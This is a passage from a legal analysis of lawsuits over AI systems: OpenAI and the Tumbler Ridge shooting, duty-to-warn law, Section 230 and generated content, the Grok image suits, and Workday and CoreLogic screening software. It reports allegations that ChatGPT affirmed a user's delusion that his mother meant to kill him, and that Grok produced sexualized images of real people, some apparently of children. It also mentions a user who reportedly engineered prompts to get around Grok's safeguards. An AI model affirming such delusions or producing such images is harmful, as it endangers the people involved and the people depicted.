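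OpenAI's staff also knew that the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 had described gun violence. The company banned the shooter's account over the descriptions in June 2025, and employees discussed whether to call the police but decided against it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the court filings. British Columbia's government, which is also suing, says that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

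Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss their suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Altman had apologized to the town in April (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*), but an apology does not settle whether the company had a legal duty.

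In early December, federal judge Jacqueline Corley ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). IT之家 reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively.

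The refusals are good evidence against aiding and abetting, because a company that keeps refusing is not trying to make a crime succeed. They help OpenAI less on negligence, because a lawyer for the families can ask why 1,800 refusals did not lead the company to do more. The ban also did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT, since by OpenAI's own account she complained about a new version that autumn.

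### A duty to warn

A person who learns that someone may commit a crime normally has no legal duty to tell the police or the victim. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the best-known exception. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

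The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or calling the police. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

OpenAI denies that it has such a duty in the Tumbler Ridge cases. It has a fair point that its relationship with a user differs from a psychologist's with a patient, since a psychologist examines the patient and is trained to judge whether a threat is serious. Two later rulings also help OpenAI. California's courts refused to extend the duty to threats against the public at large, in a case where a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood. In 1991, a Florida appeals court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* at all,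 though the state later passed its own reporting rule for psychiatrists.

The number of users also matters. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its software correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. If the developer had to report every flag, the police would receive about 100,000 reports, more than 99.9% of them about harmless people, including novelists and frightened teenagers. Such a duty would invade many people's privacy and might make real threats harder for the police to find.

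This objection does not apply to a much narrower duty that begins when trained employees have read a user's conversations and concluded that the user is dangerous. The families in British Columbia can argue that OpenAI's employees had done both. OpenAI can answer that such a rule would punish companies for reviewing conversations, because a company that never reviewed them would know nothing and owe no duty. Courts could reduce the incentive to avoid review by asking what a reasonable company would have found, as they do with therapists under *Tarasoff*, but they would then have to decide how much surveillance is reasonable.

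Doe's case depends less on *Tarasoff*. Her name was in the logs, so identifying her as the likely victim would have been easy. But she already knew the man was dangerous, so she would have learned little from a warning. Suspending his account in November might have limited the harassment.

### The Soelberg cases

The murder of Suzanne Adams raises a different problem, because ChatGPT allegedly supplied the motive. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT assured him he was not crazy, confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him and convinced him that she was trying to kill him.

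OpenAI cannot easily argue that these statements are facts from public sources. The usual argument that a criminal made a free choice is also weaker, since the plaintiffs say ChatGPT helped create the delusion Soelberg acted on. They still have to prove that it did, and Soelberg had a history of alcohol abuse and, according to his estate's own complaint, was "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT told him. California courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes, so ChatGPT need not have been the only cause.

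In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which sometimes allows a federal court to defer to a similar state case, and pointed to the one brought by Adams's estate. Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI is liable for either death.

Seeborg found too little overlap for that. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as saying that whether the model encouraged harm to others is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm. One jury could therefore find that ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide and another that it did not cause the murder, or the reverse.

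### How far does the comparison with guns go?

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 federal statute, generally bars victims from suing gun manufacturers or dealers over a criminal's use of a gun. *Smith & Wesson* concerned an exception to that statute. Congress has passed no similar protection for AI developers, although they have sought limits on their liability. Courts often ruled for gun makers even before 2005, so the statute is not the only reason gun makers win.

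The law is stricter about individual sales. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store in Florida sold a rifle to a man who had been drinking heavily, and he shot his former girlfriend that night. Florida's Supreme Court held that a seller could be liable for negligent entrustment, and the plaintiff did not have to show that the rifle was defective. The 2005 statute preserves such claims.

| | Gun seller | Chatbot developer |
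|---|---|---|
| General availability | Selling a lawful gun to the public is not enough for liability | Offering a useful chatbot to the public should not be enough either |
| Tailored help | A clerk who knowingly helps a customer plan an attack may be an accomplice | A tailored reply may show a bad design, but not that any employee meant to help |
| Actual knowledge | The clerk must refuse a buyer who is obviously dangerous | Staff may have to close the account, and whether they must call the police is unsettled |

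Joshi needs the middle row because she cannot show that OpenAI's staff knew about the gunman. A clerk who had answered the same questions could have put them together. The law usually attributes employees' knowledge to their company, but a chatbot is not an employee, so ChatGPT's processing of the questions does not make them known to OpenAI in the ordinary legal sense. If ChatGPT is only a tool, its logs are more like security footage that nobody has watched. Even then, Joshi can argue that a reasonable company would have built a system to raise an alarm.

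Doe and the Tumbler Ridge families can rely on the last row.

If a case reaches a jury in Florida, the tool defense may either clear the developer entirely or not reduce the damages at all. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the state's Supreme Court held that a careless company could not reduce its share of the damages by assigning fault to a deliberate attacker. The legislature changed this rule in 2023 for owners and managers of property, but the change does not appear to cover a chatbot's developer. Suppose a jury sets a family's loss at $10 million and would put 90% of the blame on the gunman and the rest on the developer. The developer could owe the full $10 million in Florida, but would owe only $1 million in a state that divides fault this way and makes each defendant pay only its own share.

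## Does Section 230 protect what an AI system writes?

Section 230 could help an AI developer more than any argument about duty or causation, because it can end a suit before the court considers whether the company was careless. It turns the conduit argument, that the words came from somebody else, into a statutory defense. AI companies have difficulty using this defense because a chatbot composes its own sentences. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide for online platforms, treats Section 230's application to AI-written text as unsettled in the courts. Two federal trial judges have refused to dismiss suits over advertisements that Meta's software allegedly helped create.

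### The words of the statute

Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court held in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Lawmakers did not want to punish services for removing bad material. Under the statute, courts may not treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider".

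*Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The words "in part" matter most for AI, because they mean that one text can have several providers. A company that helped write an unlawful sentence is therefore not protected just because someone else helped write it too.

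A defendant has to show three things:

- it provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app;
- the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the harmful information;
- somebody else provided that information.

An online chatbot easily counts as an interactive computer service, so Section 230 disputes about AI mostly concern who provided the information. Because Section 230 is an affirmative defense, a plaintiff can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that put the defense in doubt, as Judge Richard Seeborg explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026).

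### Material contribution

A service loses its Section 230 protection if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website for people looking for shared housing. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect this system, because the site itself had built the allegedly discriminatory choices into it.

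The site also gave users an empty box for additional comments, where some wrote their own discriminatory preferences. The court held the site immune for those comments because it had only published what users chose to write.

A service can therefore change a text substantially and stay immune, provided its changes are not what makes the text unlawful. The court gave the example of a website that edits a user's message. The website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a work of art, because that deletion turns an innocent message into a libel.

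### Is a chatbot a neutral tool?

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT. A chatbot produces nothing until a user types a prompt, and it builds its answer by predicting words from data that other people created. Miers compared it to a search engine and autocomplete. On this view, someone who asks for an insulting poem about a neighbor has supplied the unlawful idea, and the chatbot is a neutral tool for carrying it out.

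The statute gives this argument some support. Its definitions cover providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "translate" it, which could describe a chatbot summarizing a web page. That list helps decide who may claim the defense, but the company must still show that somebody else provided the particular statement. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing and digesting. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

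Chris Cox, the former congressman who wrote the statute with Ron Wyden, told reporters the same year that a service has immunity only if it did not help create the content. He concluded that Section 230 would be no defense when ChatGPT composes something unlawful. A legislator's opinion 27 years later does not bind judges, but Cox's reading fits the words "in part" better than Miers's does. Newspaper reporters also write on assignment and draw on what other people have said, and nobody thinks that their sources wrote the articles.

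Miers's argument is weakest when the chatbot invents something, as in *Walters*, where the embezzlement accusation came from neither the journalist's questions nor the lawsuit he asked about. The argument is stronger when the user supplies the falsehood. If a customer types "my plumber stole my copper pipes" and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, the accusation is the customer's, and the developer resembles the website that corrected the spelling. But if the customer types only "my plumber was three hours late", asks for a harsher review, and gets one that accuses the plumber of theft, the chatbot has added the libel.

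A prompt such as "write a review accusing my plumber of something terrible" falls between these examples. The customer asked for a libel, and the chatbot generated the specific accusation. The words "in whole or in part" suggest that both the customer and the developer would be responsible for creating it.

### Meta's advertising tools

Judge Seeborg, who is also presiding over the Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI, considered a similar division of labor in two cases he decided on 24 March 2026. Both involved the same kind of fraud on Meta's platforms. Scammers ran advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which respected financial professionals appeared to offer stock tips. People who clicked joined WhatsApp groups, where the scammers urged them to buy shares in an obscure Chinese company. Once the victims had pushed up the price, the scammers' accomplices sold their shares.

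In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors say they lost more than $300 million when shares in China Liberal Education Holdings fell from $7.90 to 15 cents. They blamed three of Meta's advertising tools:

- Flexible Format selected the images, layout and placement that Meta predicted would work best;
- Dynamic Creative mixed the advertiser's pictures, text and audio into different versions for different viewers;
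- Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to write new text and to create or alter images.

According to the complaint, the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 versions of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America.

Meta replied that the tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied the offending content. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of Seeborg's response. He reasoned that the advertisements were unlawful because of their false statements, and that Meta's AI had allegedly written some of those statements. He cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool added a line about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck" with a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the AI would not have written such things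 "without the inspiration from the scammers", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

That directly answers the argument that the user's prompt makes the output the user's. In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Eric Goldman says the ruling may leave Section 230 little room to cover anything new that a generative model writes, as opposed to material it copies word for word.

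Seeborg also let the investors claim that Meta had aided and abetted the fraud, which in California requires actual knowledge of it. Meta said it relied heavily on software to review advertisements. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not claim "it had no idea what was going on". The widow suing over the Florida State University shooting could cite *Bouck* to argue that OpenAI knew about the gunman because its software processed his conversations, even if no employee read them. Goldman objects, with good reason, that Seeborg dealt far too quickly with the hard question of when a machine can be said to "know" something.

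The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were the financial professionals whose names and faces the scammers had used. They said the scammers had uploaded the advertisements, but they blamed Meta for targeting and amplifying the ads. Seeborg dismissed the case, writing that Meta's tools were "content neutral on their own" and that the scammers had decided to use them for fraud. He relied on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which a mother could not sue a website whose features had allegedly facilitated the drug sale that led to her son's death.

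The Suddeth plaintiffs also invoked Section 230's exception for intellectual property, because many states give people a right to control the commercial use of their likeness. Seeborg followed earlier rulings that limit the exception to federal rights such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia read the exception more broadly in 2021, so someone whose face appears in a fake advertisement may have a better chance there than in California.

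The two complaints described similar scams on the same platforms. The difference was that only one alleged that Meta's AI had written part of the fraud, and lawyers for other victims will probably look for evidence that its AI did the same in their cases.

### How the plaintiffs ended up

Neither group has won any money. Seeborg gave the Suddeth plaintiffs 21 days to file a better complaint, and no later ruling in their case is publicly known. In June he also dismissed *Bouck*, under a 1998 statute that bars large state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying or selling certain securities, including shares on national exchanges. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026) accepted Meta's argument that the investors' own theory made the statute apply. They had escaped Section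 230 by saying that Meta made false statements, and those statements mattered only because they led people to buy shares.

Another judge in the same court dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that investors in two related cases have appealed.

The 1998 statute is an obstacle to suits by defrauded investors, but it would not stop a suit over a fake advertisement for a medicine. It also does not affect Seeborg's reasoning on Section 230, though no other judge has to follow that reasoning. Goldman notes that the Bouck investors could still try a federal securities claim, but doubts that Meta would be liable.

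### Writing, moderating and targeting

In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over cryptocurrency advertisements that impersonated him. Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case because Forrest alleged that Meta "ultimately determines" what finished advertisements look like. Seeborg thought *Bouck* was the stronger case, and he was right, because a newly written false promise adds to the fraud, while a more attractive layout may attract more readers to a false endorsement without making it any more false.

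By contrast, software that only removes other people's posts adds nothing to them. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a judge in the same district held that a platform did not lose its immunity by using generative AI to moderate content, according to Crowell & Moring.

A company can also contribute to illegality without writing anything. Samantha Liapes alleged that Facebook had kept insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. Facebook required users to state both, and it gave advertisers tools for excluding people on those grounds. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court compared this to the questionnaire in *Roommates.com* and held that Section 230 did not protect the company. The wording of the advertisements was lawful, but the targeting, which Facebook had designed, was allegedly discriminatory. In *Suddeth* the unlawful part was the wording, so targeting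 did not count against Meta.

| Case | What the company's software allegedly did | Section 230 at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Liapes* | Let advertisers exclude people by age and sex | No protection |
| *Forrest* | Assembled and optimized scam advertisements | Factual dispute, so the suit continued |
| *Ryan* | Moderated users' posts | Protected the platform |
| *Bouck* | Wrote text and made images for scam advertisements | Factual dispute, so the defense failed for the time being |
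| *Suddeth* | Delivered the scammers' own advertisements | Barred most claims |

### Design and publication

Some plaintiffs avoid the question of who wrote the content by arguing that their claims don't treat the company as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a car crash that killed their sons. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed, and users believed Snapchat rewarded anyone who recorded more than 100 miles an hour. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous product, and Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

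That line is harder to draw when the feature is meant to deliver posts. In the federal litigation over social media addiction, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and about recommending children's accounts to adults, but not claims about missing parental controls and weak age checks. In 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let state attorneys general continue with a narrowed version of their case (*Order Largely Denying in Part Meta’s Motion to Dismiss*).

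A state judge in Los Angeles was more generous to plaintiffs and let a jury consider features such as endless scrolling. In March 2026 that jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a platform liable for its design, but judges decide whether Section 230 should have kept the case from the jury.

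The federal appeals court in Philadelphia went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's software had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and therefore not information from somebody else. Other appeals courts disagree because they regard choosing what to show readers as a publisher's ordinary work. One in New York held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that Section 230 protected software that suggested Hamas's posts to users, and one in Virginia reached a similar result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit over the racist murders at a Charleston church.

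Both arguments against Section 230 immunity are easier to make when the product is a chatbot. A family suing over a missing age check can cite *Lemmon*, and one suing over the chatbot's messages does not need *Anderson*, because no other user wrote them.

### Why chatbot makers rarely use the defense

OpenAI won *Walters* without relying on Section 230, and Character Technologies relied on free speech in *Garcia*. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. But according to news reports, OpenAI's answer in *Raine* lists Section 230 among its defenses. That may mean little, since defendants often include every available defense in an answer to avoid losing the right to use it.

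The obvious reason for not raising Section 230 is that the defense would probably fail. A loss could also do lasting damage, because plaintiffs in later cases would cite the ruling. A company that wins on causation or the wording of its warnings ends the suit without risking such a ruling.

A Section 230 defense is also in tension with what AI developers argue in copyright cases, where they say that their models learn from existing works to produce something new. To use Section 230, a developer would have to argue that the output is other people's information. Opposing lawyers would quote each position against the other, although the two are not strictly contradictory because copyright law and Section 230 involve different legal tests.

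First Amendment protection is likely to be narrower than the immunity online services have now, according to Brannon and Holmes's *Section 230* (2024), an overview for Congress, so it would be a weaker substitute. Section 230 may still protect developers of chatbots that search the web. If a chatbot quotes a defamatory newspaper article word for word and links to it, the developer can plausibly argue that the newspaper provided the information.

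### The Grok image suits

The largest group of suits that could test the question concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026). Users of the social network X could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person, and Grok would post the result publicly. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that image generation opened to all X users in December 2025 and that xAI restricted it again on 8 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

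Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she alleges Grok altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood. Her complaint anticipates a Section 230 defense by calling whatever Grok generates and publishes "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge (2026).

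Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*, Miller (2026) suggests the case could test the limits of Section 230. The teenagers' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) say xAI marketed a "Spicy Mode" and instructed Grok to assume "good intent" when users mentioned "teenage" or "girl". If they can prove this, it will be hard to call Grok neutral.

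xAI's public answer has been the misuse form of the tool defense. In January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The comparison treats Grok as a host for pictures that users bring with them. In July xAI sued one of its users, alleging that he had engineered prompts to get around Grok's safeguards and make child sexual abuse material, as The Next Web reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

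In court, xAI has fought mainly over where and when the cases should continue. It asked Judge Pitts, who decided *Forrest*, to pause a proposed class action in San José during related criminal proceedings and, relying on X's terms of service, to move it to Texas. He refused both requests in September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI has had more success in New York, where a judge declined in July to delay moving one woman's suit, apparently St. Clair's, to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). No judge is publicly known to have ruled on Section 230 in any of the Grok suits.

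If xAI does raise a Section 230 defense, it can say that a user supplied both the photograph and the instruction. But the photograph was usually lawful, and the naked body in the result came from Grok. On Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*, the request inspired the image and xAI's software created it. xAI would have a better argument about images that people later reposted, since Section 230 normally covers republishing a user's post. Even then, a court might ask whether X can call the image somebody else's information when X and Grok belong to the same group of companies.

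### Minnesota's use of the word "tool"

xAI is also suing to block a Minnesota law that bans technology for making realistic nude images of identifiable people. It argues that the law violates free speech. In its court papers it calls Grok Imagine, its image generator, a "tool" and describes the output as images "that users create".

In *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office used *Dyroff*, the Section 230 precedent that helped Meta in *Suddeth*, against xAI. It quoted the case as saying that tools that help users express themselves are "not content in and of themselves". If Grok Imagine is only such a tool, the state argued, then xAI is not speaking and has no free-speech right of its own to defend.

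The state's argument that users create Grok's images could hurt people suing over them, because xAI could quote it to claim Section 230 protection for information provided by somebody else. But the more xAI presents the images as its own expression, the harder it is to argue that they came from its users. It could rely on its users' rights instead, as Character Technologies did, but Minnesota replies that xAI forbids its users to make these images and so cannot assert their rights.

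Judge Donovan Frank has not resolved this question. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that on 4 September he refused to suspend the law because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and the public interest strongly favored the state. He called the constitutional issues complex, according to MPR News (2026). Minnesota can impose fines of $500,000 per violation while the case continues.

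## Who is responsible when software recommends and a person decides?

Companies that sell scoring and screening software argue that they supply information and their customers decide. This advice-only form of the tool defense does not rely on Section 230 or free speech. It succeeded after a trial for CoreLogic, whose program searched for the kinds of criminal record a landlord had selected. It has so far failed to end a suit against Workday, whose hiring software allegedly scores applicants by criteria Workday built in. No court has decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

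### Mobley's claims against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree and suffers from anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screened applicants through Workday, and that all of them rejected him. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, and its qualifications allegedly matched those for the contract work he was already doing there. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

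Mobley sued Workday in 2023 rather than the employers, which made sense because Workday was what the 100 rejections had in common. His surviving federal claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it.

The federal laws Mobley relies on cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that employers had made Workday their agent by handing over part of their hiring to it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, backed him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

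### The contrast with a spreadsheet

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agency theory in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional employer's function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software did not apply employers' criteria "in a rote way" but took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

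Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts people by date of birth and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Likewise, an e-mail provider is not an agent when an employer uses its service to send rejections. Workday had prompted the comparison by likening itself to a company that provides training on Microsoft Excel, according to *Can AI Discriminate?*, a law firm's commentary.

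Lin didn't think it mattered that software did the work. She cited a 1982 case in which a company that administered retirement benefits was liable as an employer's agent because it used mortality tables that resulted in higher payments for men. She wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

She also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programmed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would not know, so it could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable. The example is extreme, but it identifies a weakness in the vendors' defense. Unlike a carpenter, who can see what a hammer does, an employer may be unable to see why a program gave somebody a low score.

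Workday won on several other points. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency because it did not find workers for employers. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate, and knowing about a disparity is not enough. A claim under California law that Workday had aided discrimination failed because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated.

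The case was at the pleading stage, so all of this rested on Mobley's allegations. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer sent it, but doesn't show whose rule it applied. If the employer had set the system to reject anyone without a particular licence, the e-mail would have arrived just as quickly, and Workday would be in the same position as the spreadsheet's maker.

Hilbert mistakes the ruling for a finding of liability and also reverses Workday's role, calling it a "principal" whose agent acted for it. In agency law, the principal is the party that delegates the task. Lin treated the employers as principals and Workday as their agent, so under her theory a developer can be held liable as well as the businesses that use its software.

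### The collective action

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over about the age claim. A collective action includes only people who choose to join, while a class action for damages normally includes everyone who does not opt out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a standard "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and its only direct effect was that applicants would receive notice.

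Workday argued that the group had no members because the company did not recommend anybody. Lin pointed to Workday's website, where the company promised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and to its description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin said that an applicant with a "low" score could have been denied a recommendation even if the software could not reject anyone by itself. She understood taking part in a decision to include more than making it automatically.

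She excluded anyone the software had screened only by criteria the employer chose. The spreadsheet comparison therefore affects who may join the suit as well as whether Workday is liable.

Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software since September 2020, so a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to withhold the notice.

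### Workday's evidence in 2026

Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers at Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb. More than 15,000 joined.

The day before the deadline, Lin ruled on another motion to dismiss. She rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as the employment lawyer Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. She dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because the complaint did not explain how screening software could detect that person's cancer and asthma. She also dismissed claims under California law by people from other states but let them try again. In June, she allowed California claims to continue because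 Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

The plaintiffs then asked to bring class actions for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings with which Workday responded on 10 November. In one it opposed the classes, and in the other it asked Lin to break up the age collective. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argued that:

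- for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them;
- two different companies built the three disputed features, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on;
- recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine agency job by job;
- the plaintiffs described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

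The comparison in the last point proves little, though it sounds damaging. Suppose employers without the feature interview 20% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones, while employers with it interview 20% and 12%. The feature would then be depriving older applicants of many interviews. But people who joined the suit because employers kept rejecting them would still report rejections from both kinds of employer. An expert would need to compare the interview rates of older and younger applicants at each kind of employer.

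Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not do this because the data contained no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. That could be a much bigger problem for the age claim than the argument over who decides. Lin suggested in 2025 that the parties might use graduation years in place of ages to identify people to notify, but such a rough proxy may not be good enough to prove discrimination.

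Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, the people who joined it would have to sue separately, but Mobley could continue with his own claim. The plaintiffs cannot expect much help from the federal government, because President Trump ordered its civil rights enforcers in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact. That order does not prevent private suits.

### The landlord's own filter

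CoreLogic's case went much further than Mobley's has. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a traumatic brain injury, to move in with her in Connecticut. WinnResidential, which managed the building, checked him with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's program for searching criminal records. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential turned him down. Arroyo did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge was withdrawn in April 2017, and WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June.

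Arroyo and a housing group sued CoreLogic in 2018 under the Fair Housing Act, arguing that screening by criminal records had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. After a ten-day trial without a jury, the judge in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023) ruled that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because the landlord made the decision. The Justice Department supported an appeal in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*.

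In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed with part of the trial judge's reasoning but still ruled for CoreLogic (*CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*, 2026). The court held that the Act does not exempt any type of defendant, so a software vendor can be liable. But Arroyo had to prove that CoreLogic was the proximate cause of the rejection, meaning that its conduct was connected directly enough to the harm. Showing that CoreLogic could have foreseen what landlords would do was not enough. The harm had to come at the "first step" after CoreLogic's conduct, and the landlord's choices came in between.

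WinnResidential had chosen which types and severity of offense counted and how many years back to search, up to 99 for convictions and seven for charges. It had also decided which employees could see the details, what message came with the result and whether anyone would investigate. In its default message, CoreLogic told WinnResidential to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant" and follow its own policies.

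Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" rule, under which an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor manipulates the executive who formally fires someone. The court said the rule applies when the decision-maker does not exercise independent judgment. WinnResidential was following its own screening policy rather than CoreLogic's, so the rule did not apply.

The court was right about whose policy it was, but it is doubtful that anyone at WinnResidential independently reviewed the result at first. Its leasing agent could not see the details and told Arroyo the answer was no without checking them. WinnResidential later told a state commission that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. A landlord could therefore tell a rejected tenant that it had relied on the software company, while the software company could say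 that the landlord was responsible. The court attributed this to WinnResidential, which had changed the default settings to hide the details from its leasing staff.

Arroyo had already settled with WinnResidential, so the ruling did not leave her without a remedy. The ruling is a limited precedent for AI companies. The court described CrimSAFE as a filter applied to accurate records, not as a model that predicts who will be a good tenant. Liability under the Fair Housing Act depends on who made housing unavailable, while the laws in *Mobley* expressly cover an employer's agents. Workday's case is also in California, where a different appeals court's decisions are binding.

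### SafeRent's score

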